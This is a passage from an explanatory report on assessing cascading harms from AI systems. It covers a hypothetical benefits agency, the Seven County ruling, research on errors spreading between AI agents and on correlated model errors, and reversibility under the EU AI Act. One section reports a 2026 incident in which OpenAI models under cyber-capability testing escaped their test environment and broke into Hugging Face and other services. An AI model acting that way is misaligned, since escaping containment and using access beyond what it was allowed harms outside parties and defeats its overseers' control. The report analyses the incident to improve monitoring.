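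A practical answer is to start a new row in the analysis wherever someone could still intervene. A stopped payment and the resulting zero balance share a row because nobody can usefully intervene between them, but hunger gets its own row because an emergency grant could arrive first. The causal step then seems the best basis for labelling a harm as direct or cascading, provided that no duty to analyse a harm depends on the label alone. The other four tests still make good columns in the same table, because readers will want to know who suffers the harm, who made the last decision, when it happens and who can prevent it.

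### Cascades, shared causes and small effects that add up

Engineers have a more developed vocabulary for failures that occur together. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sets out a framework for how problems in one infrastructure, such as electricity or telephones, spread to others. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes three types of failure drawn from that paper.

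In a cascading failure, a disruption in one system makes part of a second system fail. In an escalating failure, a disruption makes a separate, independent disruption worse or longer. In a common-cause failure, a single event disrupts several systems. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and damages telephone and power lines.

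A real incident can combine these types. Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe how a broken water pipe flooded a telecommunications centre in Rome in 2004. The water knocked out the main power supply, stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. Fiumicino airport then had to close its check-in desks. Banks and post offices ran late, and a power distributor lost remote control of its network. The water was the common cause of several failures inside the building, and the loss of the centre then cascaded to organisations whose own equipment the water had not reached.

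The idea of a cascade carries over fairly well from infrastructure to households. One European research project, quoted in CIPedia's *Cascading Effect*, defined cascading effects as including a "sequence of events in human subsystems" after a technological or human failure.

Cumulative effects aren't among the engineers' three types, because nothing has to fail for one to occur. For example, every office involved can truthfully report a small delay, even when those delays add up to a long one.

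One way to tell these apart is to work out what would have happened to the rest if someone had prevented the first failure.

| Type | At the benefits agency | If somebody had prevented the first failure | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A stopped payment leads to missed rent, then an eviction | The family pays its rent and stays | An emergency loan, or a letter to the landlord |
| Escalation | A stopped payment costs a family its flat when it was already behind on rent | The family is still behind but keeps its flat | A check for existing debts before any payment stops |
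| Common cause | One faulty update produces wrong flags at ten agencies | The other nine agencies still have wrong flags | Repair or withdrawal of the shared model |
| Cumulative effect | Three offices each hold back €80 | The family is short by €160 instead of €240 | A limit on what all the offices together may hold back |

An organisation that mistakes one type for another can spend money on something that doesn't work. Backups, the usual example, protect against independent failures, but the generators and batteries in Rome didn't help because the same water reached them. The agency would have the same problem if the officials who hear appeals relied on the fraud score that had produced the flag, because the appeal would not be an independent check.

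A team using HUDERIA could also easily choose the wrong measure, because the team considers cumulative and knock-on effects together under scope and may give a single answer for both.

### Counting each household once

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrongly suspended households fall behind on rent because of the suspension, and that landlords evict 30 of them. These numbers are invented, like the others for the agency. Landlords also evict 20 households that were already behind for unrelated reasons but would have kept their homes without the suspension. The suspensions therefore lead to 50 evictions a year, 30 from cascades alone and 20 from escalation.

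A careless report would add 1,000 stopped payments, 300 cases of arrears and 50 evictions and announce that the model had harmed 1,350 households. It harmed 1,000, some of them more than once. To avoid the error, the analyst assigns each household to the furthest point it reached:

- 680 households lose their payment and suffer no new harm to their housing.
- 270 fall behind on rent and keep their homes.
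- 50 lose their homes.

These groups don't overlap, and they add up to 1,000. The 1,350 figure is still useful as a count of harms, because each harm may need its own remedy. A family that has lost its flat needs back pay and a new flat, and may also need help with its arrears.

It is easier to double-count money than people. Each household goes without €2,000 over the eight weeks (8 × €250). If a family then owes its landlord €1,200, that debt is mostly the same missing money, and adding it would overstate the loss as €3,200. The analyst should add only the extra losses the cascade causes, such as late fees, interest on a loan or the cost of moving.

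Households can also appear in more than one organisation's analysis. If two agencies each report 1,000 wrongly suspended households and 150 are on both lists, the true total is 1,850. The agencies can find the exact overlap only by comparing names, which is another use of claimants' personal data. It would often be good enough to make a rough estimate of the overlap from a small sample and state it.

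### How much a cascade adds

The work in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* starts from a simple picture, in which a few initial failures lead to a series of further ones. The simplest way to put numbers on that picture is to suppose that each harm sets off m further harms on average. If N harms start the process, they set off N × m more, those set off N × m² more, and so on. As long as m is below 1, the steps shrink and the sum is finite:

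N + Nm + Nm² + Nm³ + … = N ÷ (1 − m)

If 1,000 payments are stopped and m is 0.3, the steps are 1,000, 300, 90, 27 and so on, for a total of about 1,430. If m is 0.9, the total is 10,000. The next table shows the total for each initial harm and how it changes if the estimate of m is slightly wrong.

| Estimate of m | Total harms per initial harm | If m is really 0.05 lower | If m is really 0.05 higher |
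|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |

An error of 0.05 in m hardly matters when m is low, but it can double the total when m is near 1. An analyst who thinks m is about 0.9 should therefore report a range of about 7 to 20 times the initial harm instead of a single figure of ten. Ten is also too low as an expected value if m is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. The expected total is then the average of 6.7 and 20, which is 13.3, a third more than the figure for 0.9.

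To estimate a rate of about 30% to within 0.05 (five percentage points) with 95% confidence, the agency would have to follow about 320 households through the months after the suspension.

The formula also helps an agency decide whether to spend money on lowering m or on reducing wrong flags. When m is 0.9, lowering it to 0.8 halves the total, as would halving the number of wrong flags, so an agency that works only on its model's accuracy may be neglecting the more useful change. When m is 0.3, lowering it to 0.2 reduces the total by only an eighth, and the agency would usually do better to reduce wrong flags.

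In real cascades, m changes from step to step. At the agency, 1,000 stopped payments set off 320 further harms (300 cases of arrears and 20 of the evictions), so m is 0.32. The 300 cases of arrears then set off the other 30 evictions, so m falls to 0.1. The total is 1,350 harms, while the formula with m fixed at 0.32 would give about 1,470.

But m can rise again at later steps. If each eviction brings two more harms on average, such as a lost job and a child's change of school, then m is 2 at that step and the total grows by 100. The cascade still ends, because few households get that far, but an analyst who measured the early steps and assumed the later ones were similar could miss the most serious part.

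The size of the initial failure also matters. If a faulty update affects ten agencies, the hostels may be full, so each eviction does more damage. An m from a quiet year is therefore a poor guide to a year with a large failure, when the agency would most need it.

The formula also counts a late fee and a lost home as one harm each. Evictions make up less than 4% of the agency's 1,350 harms. The multiplier is useful for showing how sensitive a total is, but the analyst still has to rate each kind of harm separately.

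### What the Supreme Court held in *Seven County*

An impact analysis has to stop somewhere, even though the sum of effects could in principle go on forever. The US Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025. In the same ruling, it told judges to defer to agencies' environmental reviews.

A group of seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin to distant refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, wrote an environmental impact statement and approved the line. It didn't study the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast in detail. An appeals court overturned the approval in 2023. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), the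 court reasoned that more oil production was the railway's "undisputed purpose" and that the Board could have refused permission because of the harm.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision, but for two different reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the five in the majority held that the "mere foreseeability" of a later project doesn't oblige an agency to study it, even if the later project could not happen without the one under review. The agency may draw a "manageable line" around the effects of its own project and leave out projects that are separate in time or place.

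Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues relied on the Board's powers instead. In their view, an agency need not study an effect if it could not lawfully change or reject the project because of that effect. Railways of this kind have to carry whatever freight their customers bring, so the Board could not have rejected the line for carrying oil.

Kranz and Perls point out that the majority opinion still allowed for distant effects of the project itself, such as run-off that harms fish miles downstream or emissions that drift into another area. An agency may also study more than the minimum.

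The case concerns a railway and one environmental statute, but the benefits agency's lawyers could borrow its reasoning to defend the model, arguing that a landlord is a third party whose decisions lie outside the agency's authority. Comparing the evictions to run-off seems more sensible, since a landlord who evicts a tenant for unpaid rent is not starting a separate project. Justice Sotomayor's test would help the agency even less. If the law allows the agency to keep paying benefits while it investigates, it can change its plan because of the evictions, so it would have to study them.

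### The case for a wider scope

The majority had a practical reason for its decision. The Board's statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, and more than three years after the railway was approved, work on it had not begun, according to the opinion as reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. If a statement that long can still be too short, an agency cannot know when its own is complete. The majority also described the statute as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

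Critics mostly accept that an analysis needs a limit but object to this one. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, calls it sensible to begin with the proposed action, because the statute does. It disputes the next step, in which a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". Proximate causation is a legal term for a link close enough to make someone responsible.

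An earlier post on the same blog, Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)*, argued against that step. In an ordinary injury case, a court may limit how far responsibility extends to keep liability in proportion to fault. That reason doesn't apply to an environmental review, which imposes no damages on the agency. Even in injury cases, a third party's foreseeable act generally doesn't end the defendant's liability.

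The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* also alleges an inconsistency. To sue in a federal court, people must show that their loss is "fairly traceable" to what they complain about. By that standard, the owners of the oil rights could have sued if the Board had cancelled the railway, yet the same chain from railway to oil was considered too weak to belong in a report. The Court could defend the difference because the two tests serve different purposes, but the comparison weakens any claim that the chain is obviously broken.

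Kranz and Perls raise the objection that matters most for AI. The majority assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining in their own reviews. It gave no evidence for this and didn't consider what happens if more projects become exempt from review. At the benefits agency, the assumption would clearly be false. The landlord sees unpaid rent, the court sees a valid notice and the hostel sees a homeless family. Only the agency knows that a wrong flag came first, so if it leaves the evictions out, nobody's analysis will include them.

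O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that in the ruling's first year, courts used it to review environmental statements less closely and defer more to the government. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, regards the ruling as a blow to the statute's basic purpose and suggests that recent legislation may be partly responsible.

For an impact analysis of an AI system, the critics have the better argument about third parties. An agency doesn't accept liability for evictions by describing them in a report, and it can't reduce them if it never looks for them. But the majority is right that foreseeability alone is too weak a limit, because an analyst with a little imagination can foresee almost anything.

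### Rules for where to stop

In one possible chain at the agency, a landlord evicts a family, the daughter changes school, she fails an exam that summer, and at thirty she earns less than she would have done. Each link is harder to trace to the flag than the one before.

An analysis limited to foreseeable effects would probably stop at the exam. A tenants' adviser would expect some evictions after eight weeks without income, and a teacher would expect a sudden move to hurt some pupils, but nobody could say much about one girl's earnings at thirty. Judging foreseeability by what people who know the area would expect is safer than judging it by what occurs to the project team, because a less curious team would otherwise leave out more effects.

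An unlikely branch may still be worth following if the harm at the end of it is grave. But multiplying severity by probability can hide such a harm. Stergiopoulos and colleagues calculate the risk at the end of a chain by multiplying the likelihoods of all its links by the impact of the last one, rated from 1 to 9. Suppose arrears rate a 4 and eviction rates a 9. The risk from arrears is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2. The risk from an eviction that follows them is 0.3 × 0.1 × 9, or 0.27. If the agency dropped every branch with a risk below 0.5, it would keep the arrears and drop the evictions. Grave harms therefore need a separate threshold, as they would have under an override rule.

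When the likelihoods are unknown, as they often are, Stergiopoulos and colleagues use a simpler version of the sum that assumes every failure spreads to the next system. The eviction then counts for its full 9. This is the opposite of Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when the answer is unknown.

Control is the easiest of these tests to misuse. The agency controls the decision to stop the payment, but it could claim that evictions are outside its control because it doesn't control landlords. The Congressional Research Service draws the same distinction between effects an agency can regulate directly and effects of actions it has the power to take. The second, broader meaning of control is the right one for an impact analysis, because the agency can prevent an eviction without any power over the landlord.

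There is also good reason to stop tracing a cascade when the agency has no separate control over the later harms. If the agency keeps the family in its flat, the daughter stays at her school and the harms that would have followed from a move are avoided too. Estimating her earnings at age thirty would not point to any new safeguard, but it could affect how much the agency should spend on the existing ones. The analysis should therefore mention the later harms briefly, but it probably doesn't need to model them.

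These tests suggest following a branch as long as informed people would expect the next harm, that harm is serious or common, and knowing about it could change what the deployer does. The analyst can stop when any of these conditions fails.

A limit on the number of steps would be simpler, and some evidence supports one. Stergiopoulos and colleagues report that large cascades between infrastructures are more frequent than expected but rarely affect anything four or five links away. Their data come from media reports, which probably miss remote effects, so cascades may reach further. An agency could also get round a limit of four steps by splitting the early steps into smaller ones.

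The same data show, more usefully, that cascades tend to be wide. Failures in energy and communications spread mainly to other sectors, because many sectors depend directly on those services. An analyst with limited time should therefore list everyone who relies on the household's payment before tracing the effects on any one of them further. The list might include the landlord, the electricity company, the childminder and the relative who lent money last month.

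The report should state where the analyst stopped tracing effects and why. In *Seven County* the majority asked whether the agency's choices were "reasonable and reasonably explained", and the second half of that test suits an impact analysis. The explanation can be one line, such as "We followed evictions as far as the loss of a school term and did not estimate later earnings." A tenants' adviser can then object that the agency overlooked families who lose their jobs when they move to a hostel across the city.

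## Whether cascades can be foreseen before deployment

The advice to follow a branch for as long as informed people would expect the next harm only works if people can foresee those harms. Researchers have tested this by asking people to list the harms a planned system might cause, and by planting errors in groups of AI systems to see how far the errors spread. An unplanned test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company.

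### How well people list harms

Software to help with such lists has existed for several years. *RiskLens* (2026), which presents a newer tool for matching incidents to products, describes two earlier tools. AHA! (2023) uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could affect different people, and Farsight (2024) finds reports of past incidents that resemble a developer's project. More recent experiments compare people with and without this kind of help.

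Without help, people tend to think of the same few harms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of AI health products. One group first read short AI-generated stories about such products helping or hurting someone, another discussed the stories with simulated experts, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types. Three types made up 79% of the harms the control group described: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy.

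The study measures the variety of harms in participants' answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types. Entropy was 2.33 bits in the control group, 2.93 for people who read the stories and 3.70 for those who also discussed them. These values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types, out of 17. The difference is large, but the study was small, its two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the harms, and some participants may have repeated harms they had just read about.

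*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI means "responsible AI", describes a test with 29 people who build machine-learning systems, most of them not especially interested in ethics. They looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either plain generated stories or more concrete and surprising ones.

| Average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
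|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm found with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with vivid stories spent twice as long on the task as people with plain ones and listed slightly fewer harms per minute. But they found new categories of harm at more than twice the rate, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Everyone worked without stories first, so practice could explain some of the change between rounds, though not the gap between the two groups. The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on impact analyses, because it shows that before they had any help, these professionals found on average fewer than 1.5 harms each in systems they knew well.

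Teams do better than individuals working alone for a few minutes, but AI assistance adds less than the total number of impacts suggests. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, who considered either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Teams with an AI assistant produced 48% more impacts for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system, but the chatbot figure includes benefits and mitigations. Counting only risks, they produced 20% more for the chatbot (96 compared with 80) and about 10% more for the kidney system (46 compared with 42). Each comparison had only two or three workshops on each side, so one talkative team could account for differences of this size.

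For cascades, the kind of risk identified matters more than the number of risks. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people came up with on their own were more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. If the benefits agency let an assistant draft its list, the list might cover error rates thoroughly and landlords very little. One participant also said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Practitioners who tried *Privy* (2025), a tool for privacy assessments, similarly worried that generated text would bias their thinking.

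None of these experiments reports indirect harms as a separate result. Some of the workshop teams drew a futures wheel, a diagram of three rings, each holding the consequences of the one inside it. This is close to a map of a cascade, but the main results combine all the rings. The evidence therefore supports using stories and discussion to broaden a list of harms, but it doesn't show whether these methods would help an agency's staff foresee how a missed payment could lead to an eviction.

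The experiments also judged predicted harms on plausibility or variety and did not check whether they later happened. An agency could check this cheaply by having its officials and a group of tenants' advisers each write and seal a list of expected harms before launch. After a year, someone would compare both lists with what had happened to the first few hundred wrongly flagged households.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

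An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a database. At the benefits agency, one agent might read a claim, another compare it with wage records and a third write to the claimant. If the first misreads a salary, the others may correct the mistake or build on it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the risks from groups of agents as a separate subject. One such risk is false consensus, in which agents reinforce a wrong answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The agents may share a base model and so make the same mistake separately, or they may start with different answers and move towards the apparent majority. An agency could reduce the second problem by having each agent record its answer before it sees the others, but this wouldn't help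 with mistakes that come from a shared base model.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether errors grow as they pass from agent to agent. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted one error in the first agent's instructions in each of six multi-agent frameworks. In five of the six, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some groups where an agent was assigned to review the others' work. Like a cascade of harms, this spread can happen when the multiplier m is above 1.

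Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found by contrast that each agent in a chain tended to reduce the unsupported claims it received from the one before. They ran 500 chains of agents in ten fields of knowledge, using three models, and scored each answer for claims that reference facts didn't support. In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later agents removed a few true claims along with the doubtful ones.

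The two results are compatible because the errors entered in different places. In the chains, later agents received the original question and could revise an earlier answer. The planted error was in the instructions, which agents have more reason to rely on. At the benefits agency, a later agent may well detect a wrong salary in one claimant's file. It is less likely to flag an instruction that treats uneven income as a sign of fraud, and that mistake affects every claimant whose income is uneven.

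How the agents are organised also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 set-ups on six benchmarks. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which quotes the study's figures, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and 4.4 when a central agent coordinated them. *Biological Motifs* also offers a simple model in which the coordinator catches a fixed share of errors. Catching about three-quarters of them would explain the roughly fourfold difference, because only a quarter would get through. But in the scaling study's own regression, the amplification measure had no clear effect on performance after controlling for other features, so a large factor is a reason to look more closely at a system but is not enough to predict harm.

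Testing each agent separately may give a better forecast. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to errors and used those responses to predict how far errors would spread through the whole group. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. They used three base models from one family, six workflows and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The result supports testing before deployment, at least when one organisation can examine every agent and the tasks have known answers.

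Rare failures are harder to find this way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. A sample of 50 failed runs contained all the broad and narrower categories and about 81% of the specific types. It took 500 runs to find 95% of the types and 2,000 to find 99%. These percentages slightly overstate coverage, because the full list contains only the types that appeared in the 3,211 runs.

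The samples also contain only failures. If one run in ten fails, an agency needs about 500 runs to collect 50 failures and about 20,000 to collect 2,000. A developer can probably do that many runs with software that finishes in seconds, but nobody can when the process involves a person, such as a landlord.

Often no single organisation can test the whole chain. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each company usually sees and controls only its own components. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a third component writes a response. His employer ends up with a formal report about what was only a moment of stress. Testing any one component could miss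 this, because each may be working as its supplier intended.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Ten benefits agencies could try to avoid a common-cause failure by buying from ten different suppliers, but this helps less than the earlier calculation with ten unrelated models suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time among the 71 models, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time among the 349, against 13% by chance.

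Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Agencies that all buy the best model available may therefore increasingly make the same mistakes. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, and a procurement officer comparing brand names would have counted them as independent.

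Models' errors overlap on forecasts as well as exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have been trained on the answers to some questions, which could affect these correlations.

A second opinion from the same model is worth even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of agents running on the same model was 0.68. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group of N is

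N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation. For ten agents this gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. If the benefits agency asked ten copies of its model to review a flag and all ten agreed, it would have learned little more than it knew after the first.

A majority vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote couldn't identify which model was right.

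Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way gave between 0.2 and 4.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions on each of the ten benchmarks tested. The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the chosen groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Leaving more questions unanswered would be useful for the benefits agency, because when its models disagreed, an investigator could read the file before the payment stopped.

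The effect on households could be large. Suppose that every family at the first agency also claims from a second one, which uses another company's model, and that each model wrongly flags about 1% of honest claimants. If the first model wrongly flagged 1,000 families and the models' errors were independent, the second would wrongly flag about 10 of the same families, who would lose both payments. If it repeated half of the first model's errors, 500 families would lose both. These studies tested language models, and fraud models trained on each agency's own records may share fewer errors. The agencies could measure the overlap before launch by running both models on the same old claims.

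Shared errors don't always make people worse off. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers and random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When the employers used various language models, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates for every job. In a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. The best applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

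A family that loses its benefits through one agency's mistake gets no such compensation, because other agencies don't become more generous in response. Kim and colleagues want the organisations that publish model rankings to also track the errors that models share. They note that laws such as New York City's already require companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that few studies look across several employers at once.

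### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in deployment and had meant to isolate the test environment. The models escaped that environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the models were looking for solutions to the test.

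Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but it rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI later reported that the models that gained this access had also got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said the agent had reached it too. Modal Labs may have been one of those four services.

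Measured in causal steps, the break-in was a direct harm, because the agents' own actions caused it. The work it created for Hugging Face's users was a cascade effect. Because the chain was short, a rule about how many steps to follow would not have helped. An analyst would have had to think of a company that wasn't using the system and wasn't the subject of any decision by it.

Article 27's human-rights assessment would not have helped, because it doesn't cover a company's internal cyber test. A team that used HUDERIA voluntarily would have considered who might be affected, but it could easily have listed nobody, because the test had no users and everyone believed the environment was closed.

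Canada's questionnaire would not have applied either, since the test made no decisions about clients. The form adds points for connections to other IT systems, but staff would have based their answer on the planned isolation. That would have lowered the score, even though the isolation failed.

The systemic-risk view comes closest. The EU code's list always includes loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, and Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched a type of attack the industry had been predicting. An analyst might also have considered who outside OpenAI held material related to the test. OpenAI reports that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold some. The analyst could have made the same inference and identified Hugging Face, or at least platforms like it, as a possible target. The four other services would have been much harder to identify.

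Even this is partly hindsight. The code's timing also doesn't fit the case well, because its main steps lead up to putting a model on the market, and one of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An impact analysis that began at deployment would have come too late.

People who favor correcting harms after the fact wouldn't expect anyone to have listed Hugging Face in advance, and they could reasonably cite the incident as an argument against long forecasts. But their remedy would also have worked badly, because an injured party has to know whose system caused the harm before it can demand a correction. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI announced its models' involvement five days later.

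The agents also moved so quickly that even a prompt complaint would probably have come too late to prevent the intrusion. It spread into several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend, and the company logged more than 17,000 events.

Some precautions didn't require knowing exactly who would be harmed. An alarm for any contact between a test and the outside world would have protected Hugging Face as well as companies nobody had thought of. OpenAI concluded that it needs stronger monitoring during internal testing.

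### What to forecast and what to monitor

The evidence supports forecasting some cascades in detail and others only in outline. Monitoring has to supply the rest:

| Kind of cascade | What an analyst can find out before launch | What monitoring must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A harm spreads through a household's ordinary obligations | The likely steps, with help from people who know the area | How often each step happens, and to which groups |
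| Errors pass between agents that one organisation controls | How readily each agent repeats or corrects a planted error | Rare failures, and the effects of any new model, tool or instruction |
| Different organisations' models make the same mistake | The amount of overlap, if the organisations compare test results | People whom several organisations wrongly flag |
| Agents act outside their intended setting | The type of event, and perhaps the type of victim | Contact with outside systems, including during internal tests |

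Monitoring can also miss rare harms. If the benefits agency follows 300 wrongly flagged households and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of households followed. At 1,000 wrong flags a year, as many as about ten households could suffer that harm each year.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 1,000 wrongly flagged households, the agency would have to follow about 3,000 of them, or three years' worth of its wrong flags. Ten agencies that pooled their records would reach that number in less than four months. This is a strong argument for a shared register, even if each agency writes its own forecast.

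The follow-up should also include an open question, such as "What else happened after your payment stopped?", because a form that lists only arrears and evictions will miss other harms. The agency also needs a way for landlords, schools and other outsiders to report problems, since the people harmed may not be claimants. Hugging Face, for example, had to start its investigation without knowing whom to call.

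## What makes a harm reversible and how to document it

When a landlord reports that a tenant's payment has stopped by mistake, the agency has to know whether it can still reverse the harm. That depends on what it means by "reversal", which can refer to rolling back a system, annulling a decision or restoring a person to their earlier position.

| What the agency reverses | How it does so | Time needed | What can remain |
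|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Engineers reinstall last year's model | An hour | Every payment that the new model stopped is still stopped |
| The decision | An investigator cancels the flag, and the payment office sends back pay | Three days from the investigator's decision | Late fees, a bad reference, an eviction notice |
| The person's situation | Staff find the family a comparable flat, pay for the move and correct the records at other offices | Up to a year | A lost school term, and the memory of being accused |

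Most claims that a system is "fully reversible" are about the first row. Engineers can truthfully make such a claim even while 154 honest households have no money.

A rollback can even interfere with the other two. Suppose the engineers restore Monday's copy of the claims database on Friday. This removes the wrong flags, but it also erases the change of address that a claimant sent on Wednesday and the list of households that the faulty model flagged. Without that list, the agency doesn't know whom to pay. It should save a copy of the faulty records before anyone repairs them.

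### What HUDERIA and the AI Act count as reversible

The Council of Europe's HUDERIA defines reversibility as the degree to which effort can return the people affected to "a situation similar or equivalent to their situation before the impact". The effort needed depends on their circumstances. A couple with savings may need only their back pay, while a single parent with an eviction notice may also need a lawyer and somewhere to store the furniture.

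People can disagree about what counts as "equivalent". A flat of the same size on the other side of the city is formally equivalent, but less so for a family whose grandmother used to collect the children from school. The agency should ask the family before it records the harm as reversed.

The AI Act uses the idea in three places, each time for something different:

| Provision | What has to be reversible | What it means for the benefits agency |
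|---|---|---|
| Article 7(2)(i) | The outcome of using AI | A wrongly stopped payment doesn't count as easily reversible if it harms a fundamental right |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | The system's output and its operation | An investigator must be able to override a flag or stop the model |
| Article 3(49) | A disruption of critical infrastructure | Reversibility has no bearing on whether an eviction is a serious incident |

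Article 7 has the strictest wording. It lists what the European Commission must consider when it changes the list of high-risk uses, including how easily someone could correct or reverse an outcome with available technical means. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as "easily corrigible or reversible".

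This criterion can do very little to help the Commission distinguish between uses it might add to the list. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Commission may add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, so nearly every candidate will fall under the exclusion.

The exclusion would be more useful as a rule for deployers, although Article 7 doesn't bind them. It would stop the agency from calling a wrongful suspension reversible just because a clerk can easily lift it. But it is too blunt for ranking harms, since it puts a payment that arrives a day late in the same class as an eviction. HUDERIA's scale of degrees is better for ranking. An agency could sensibly use both, assuming at first that a harm to someone's rights is hard to reverse and moving to a milder rating only with evidence.

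Article 14 concerns control of the AI system. The European Commission's official online copy, *Article 14*, summarises it as a duty to design high-risk systems for human oversight. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the person overseeing the system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

A safe state is easier to define for a robot arm than for the benefits agency's model. At the agency, about 770 payments are on hold at any moment (5,000 × 8 ÷ 52). If an official presses the stop button, the model makes no new flags, but those payments stay on hold unless somebody has decided otherwise. The agency should define its safe state as one in which the payments resume.

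Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines the serious incidents that trigger reporting duties. The definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), covers incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of the listed harms, so cascade effects count. In the list as DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, the word "irreversible" appears only in the item on critical infrastructure. The other items are death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An eviction might qualify as such a breach, whether or not it was permanent. A power cut that engineers repair within six hours might not qualify under the infrastructure item, however many people it affected, though any deaths it caused would count separately.

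### Why irreversible harm deserves extra weight

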